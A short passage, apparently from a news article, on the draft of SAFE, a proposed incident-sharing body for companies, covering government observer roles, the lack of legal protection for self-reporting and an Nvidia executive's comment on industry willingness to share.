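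SAFE would look for recurring failures and recommend security measures to its members. Government agencies could take part only as observers, without control. SAFE's draft offers no formal legal protection to companies that disclose damaging information about themselves, which may discourage them from reporting. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies want to share. SAFE is still collecting comments on the draft, so there is no record yet of what companies report when an incident is embarrassing.
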